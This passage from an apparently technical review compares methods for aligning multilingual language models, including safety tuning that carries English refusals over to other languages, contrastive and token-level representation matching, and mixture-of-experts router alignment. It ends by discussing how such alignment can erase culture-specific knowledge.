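Safety training can also separate harmful from harmless content in a model's hidden states without an objective that targets those states. *MPO* (2025) is a form of preference tuning based on the reward gap, the difference between a model's internal scores for a safe and an unsafe answer. It trains the gap in other languages to match the gap in English. MPO trained only the scores, but a plot of the model's representations after training showed safe and unsafe Swahili answers more clearly separated. Separation can therefore result from a change in behaviour, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence about which causes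 the other.

Neither approach is consistently better. In Liang and colleagues' tests, MPO cut the number of unsafe Bengali answers in Qwen2.5-7B from 98 to 25, while the weight edit cut it to 60. In Llama-3.2-3B the weight edit did better, leaving 65 unsafe answers compared with 91 after MPO. Using both methods gave the lowest counts, 11 in Qwen and 58 in Llama, so their effects don't fully overlap.

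Self-distillation does not require safe answers in each language. In Qin, Wang and colleagues' *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), one model acts as both teacher and student. The student receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's, so the student learns to respond as if it had also received the English version.

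Some tokens matter more than others, because a refusal often depends on its first few words. Qin and colleagues give token $t$ the weight

$$w_t=\left(1-\frac{H_t}{\log K}\right)\left(1-p_S(y_t^*)\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities over its $K$ most likely tokens (32 in the main experiments), and $p_S(y_t^*)$ is the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability close to 1 as the first word of the answer and the student gives it 0.1, the weight is about 0.9. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight is about 0.05.

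Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested in ten languages. They report that self-distillation was safer than ordinary fine-tuning and six forms of preference tuning, and that it generalised to languages outside those four.

Their comparison models show the limits of simply adding multilingual data. The original Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 94.9 per cent of the Swahili requests in MultiJail. DPO left that rate unchanged, and SFT raised it to 96.2 per cent. In Javanese, SFT raised the rate from 19.7 to 35.9 per cent. Neither language was in the training data, and the refusals learned in the four training languages evidently did not carry over.

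### Matching translations in the middle layers

For general ability, the usual approach is to bring translations closer together. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, alternated training on a task with training on parallel sentences. For a sentence $s$ and its translation $t$, the second kind of training minimises a contrastive loss:

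$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(h_s,h_t)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{v\in\mathcal B}\exp\left(\cos(h_s,h_v)/\tau\right)}$$

Here $h$ is a sentence's average hidden state at the chosen layer, $\mathcal B$ is a batch of candidate sentences that includes the true translation $t$, and $\tau$ controls how heavily the closest wrong candidates count. The loss falls as $s$ becomes more similar to $t$ than to the other candidates.

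This doesn't necessarily move the languages together. In the earlier four-point example, English A has a loss of 0.60 when $\tau=1$ and the two Hindi sentences are the candidates. Reducing the language offset from 3 to 1 lowers the loss to 0.31, but so does keeping the offset at 3 and tripling the content coordinate. The model can therefore reduce the loss by making different sentences more distinct.

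Liu and Niehues chose the middle layers because translation retrieval worked best there. Retrieval accuracy in those layers also predicted how well a model fine-tuned in five languages would perform in 25 others. The task was slot filling, which means labelling details such as the time and place in a spoken command.

Applying the loss at layer 8, 16 or 32 of Llama 3 gave average slot-filling F1 scores of 58.0, 61.7 and 62.0 in the transfer languages, compared with 60.2 without the loss. Layer 32, the last layer, had a slightly higher average than layer 16, but its gains were less even across languages. Layer 16 was best for translation. Applying the loss there also improved retrieval in several earlier layers, whereas applying it at the last layer had little effect on other layers.

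The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that includes the contrastive loss. There are 15 transfer languages for slot filling and three (Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian) for translation from English. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Model and task | Retrieval accuracy | Performance in transfer languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, slot filling | 39.4% → 73.2% | F1 60.2 → 61.7 |
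| Llama 3, translation | 55.3% → 84.5% | COMET 79.6 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5, slot filling | 20.9% → 20.5% | F1 53.5 → 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5, translation | 38.8% → 75.6% | COMET 76.9 → 76.9 |

The Llama results fit the idea that greater similarity improves transfer, but the Qwen results do not. Qwen's slot filling improved without better retrieval, and its translations from English did not improve even though retrieval accuracy nearly doubled. (The retrieval scores after translation training may be too high, because some test sentences were also in the training data.)

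The translation experiment is better controlled than the slot-filling one because it used the same sentence pairs for the task and the contrastive loss. In slot filling, the contrastive loss used parallel sentences that the comparison model never saw. Llama's F1 rose by 3.8 points in the five languages of those sentences and by about 0.4 in the other ten. The extra text could explain part of that difference.

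Performance also fell on some tasks. Qwen got slightly worse at translating between English and the five training languages, with its COMET score falling from 78.4 to 77.6. On a harder task, extracting names from text into a structured format, Llama lost an average of one point in the languages it was trained on and 2.2 points in Chinese. Liu and Niehues suggest that matching whole sentences may interfere with processing longer texts.

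### Matching tokens instead of sentences

Averaging a sentence's hidden states discards word-level detail, and pulling the averages together may remove information that the model needs about the language. Yamamoto and colleagues address both problems with a method called CAROT:

1. From each token's hidden state, they remove the part from which a linear classifier could identify the language.
2. They match what remains of each token to the tokens of the English translation, using optimal transport, a technique that finds the pairing with the lowest total distance. Tokens without a clear counterpart can stay unmatched.
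3. They move each matched token towards its English counterparts and restore the language part.

Suppose the English version of a word lies at (3, 1) and the Hindi version at (−3, 0.4), where the first coordinate represents language and the second represents content. A complete match in content would move the Hindi version to (−3, 1), leaving its language coordinate unchanged.

Applying CAROT while the models answered questions raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on factual questions from 56.8 to 68.0 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on reading comprehension from 74.7 to 81.9 per cent. Simply adding the average difference between English and the other language left Llama's reading score at 74.5 per cent. It also reduced the share of answers in the right language from 87.7 to 80.7 per cent, whereas CAROT reduced it to 85.3 per cent.

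These interventions change hidden states directly, so they show that the states in the early-to-middle layers affect the answer. But the method needs an English translation of every question and copies content from it. The gain may therefore come from giving the model a question it has already processed well in English, which is a more specific effect than general similarity between languages.

CAROT can also serve as a training target, so that the finished model needs no translations. The trained models were the most accurate in 11 of 18 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning and Liu and Niehues' loss. The factual questions in languages outside the fine-tuning data gave a clear warning:

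| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.3% | 51.6% |
| With the contrastive loss | 47.0% | 40.9% |
| With CAROT | 56.1% | 45.0% |

The contrastive loss reduced accuracy in both models, and CAROT reduced it in Qwen. One possible reason is that Yamamoto and colleagues calculated the language part before training and then kept it fixed. In Llama, the directions that carry language turned by an average of 40 degrees during training, so the method may have protected the wrong ones.

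### Matching which experts a model uses

Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models Using MoE Routers*, matched the model's internal choices instead of its hidden states. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged the routing weights over a sentence and trained the model to use the experts in similar proportions for a translation:

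$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+\frac{\alpha}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\bar p_{\text{en},l}\,\Vert\,\bar p_{x,l}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $M$ is a set of middle layers, and $\bar p_{\text{en},l}$ and $\bar p_{x,l}$ are the average routing weights at layer $l$ for English and the other language. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when these weights match. With two experts, it is 0.19 if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for English and 0.5 each for the other language. The updates come only through the other language's text, so they push that language towards English, not the reverse.

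The comparison model was trained on the same target-language text without the routing term. This is the best-controlled test of whether greater similarity improves general ability. Across 14 combinations of model and language, including Telugu, Kyrgyz, Thai and Sinhala, the routing term raised the average benchmark score in 13 and left it unchanged in one. The gains are small, averaging 0.9 points, but they are consistent enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

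Based on the published averages, the extra text alone raised scores by 2.9 points, and the routing term added another 0.9. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the Kannada score rose from 47.5 to 55.5 with the text alone and to 56.4 with both. Training data in the right language seems to matter more than the geometry, at least for a short run of 200,000 examples.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden states also became more similar to those for English, but the improvement could have come as much from sharing experts as from closer hidden states. When Bandarkar and colleagues applied a hidden-state loss to one small model instead, the Sinhala score rose from 26.1 to 26.3 and the Hungarian score fell from 37.4 to 36.9. The routing loss gave 26.8 for Sinhala and 38.1 for Hungarian. Two languages are too few to rank the two losses in general. The Hungarian result again shows that making averaged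 hidden states more similar does not guarantee better performance.

### When answers should differ

If the hidden states that determine an answer were the same for an English question and its Hindi translation, the answers would be the same too. That is useful for a question like what percentage of the body is water, but harmful when someone in India asks for the emergency number and the model answers 911.

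Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) call this loss "cultural erasure" in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*. They measured it with two multiple-choice benchmarks. Global MMLU has academic and professional questions whose answers should be the same everywhere. BLEnD asks about everyday life in particular places. Han and colleagues removed phrases such as "in Greece" from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the place from the language.

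Transfer here means the change in Global MMLU accuracy, and localisation means the change in BLEnD accuracy, both relative to the original model. Plotting the two against each other shows whether a gain in shared knowledge comes with a loss of local knowledge. The tests used the base version of Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

All four methods for bringing languages together improved average transfer, and all reduced localisation:

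- Training on translated instructions raised Global MMLU accuracy by 0.9 points and did the least damage on BLEnD.
- Adding Liu and Niehues' contrastive loss gave the largest gain in transfer, 2.3 points.
- Cross-lingual optimisation, a variant of DPO, gained 1.9 points in transfer but lost 3.4 on BLEnD, the largest loss.
- Adding an English direction to the hidden states while the model ran gained only 0.3 points.

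The DPO variant makes language part of the preference by favouring an answer in the language of the question, Greek or English, over one in the other language. Even when the answers were in Greek, their content evidently did not stay Greek.

The training data may be part of the cause. The Greek answers were machine translations of answers to English questions, so they could teach the model English-speaking assumptions even if its representations did not move. Steering adds no training text, so it better isolates the effect of moving the hidden states. Using the English direction to steer the model trained on translated instructions lowered BLEnD accuracy from 46.90 to 46.45 per cent and raised Global MMLU accuracy from 59.74 to 59.90. This suggests that such movement can cause some cultural loss, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

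Han and colleagues' remedy adds two directions at different layers. The second, "local" direction is the average difference between questions that name a place and the same questions without it. In the earlier layers, it pointed much the same way as the English direction, so the two interfered, but they became nearly perpendicular around layer 28 of the model's 48. Adding the English direction at layer 20 and the local one at layer 28 improved both transfer and localisation compared with adding the English direction alone. It also made the models less likely to choose answers associated with the United States or Britain.

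The recovery was only partial. Models trained with the contrastive loss or the DPO variant responded less to steering. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that training had permanently destroyed some cultural knowledge. The evidence is weak, because steering along one fixed direction could fail to retrieve knowledge the model still has. Asking the same questions with the place name restored would be a simple check.

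BLEnD also uses language as a proxy for location, with Spanish standing for Spain. A model that learned this rule would mislead someone in Mexico who asked a question in Spanish. Some of the measured loss could therefore be acceptable if the model prompted users for their location, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

CAROT might reduce the loss of cultural knowledge because it preserves the language part of each hidden state, but Yamamoto and colleagues did not test cultural knowledge. The safety methods carry a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anchoring refusals to English neurons could impose English-speaking safety norms on other cultures. Like Liang and colleagues, they checked for side effects with maths and general-knowledge tests, which would not detect that kind of cultural loss.
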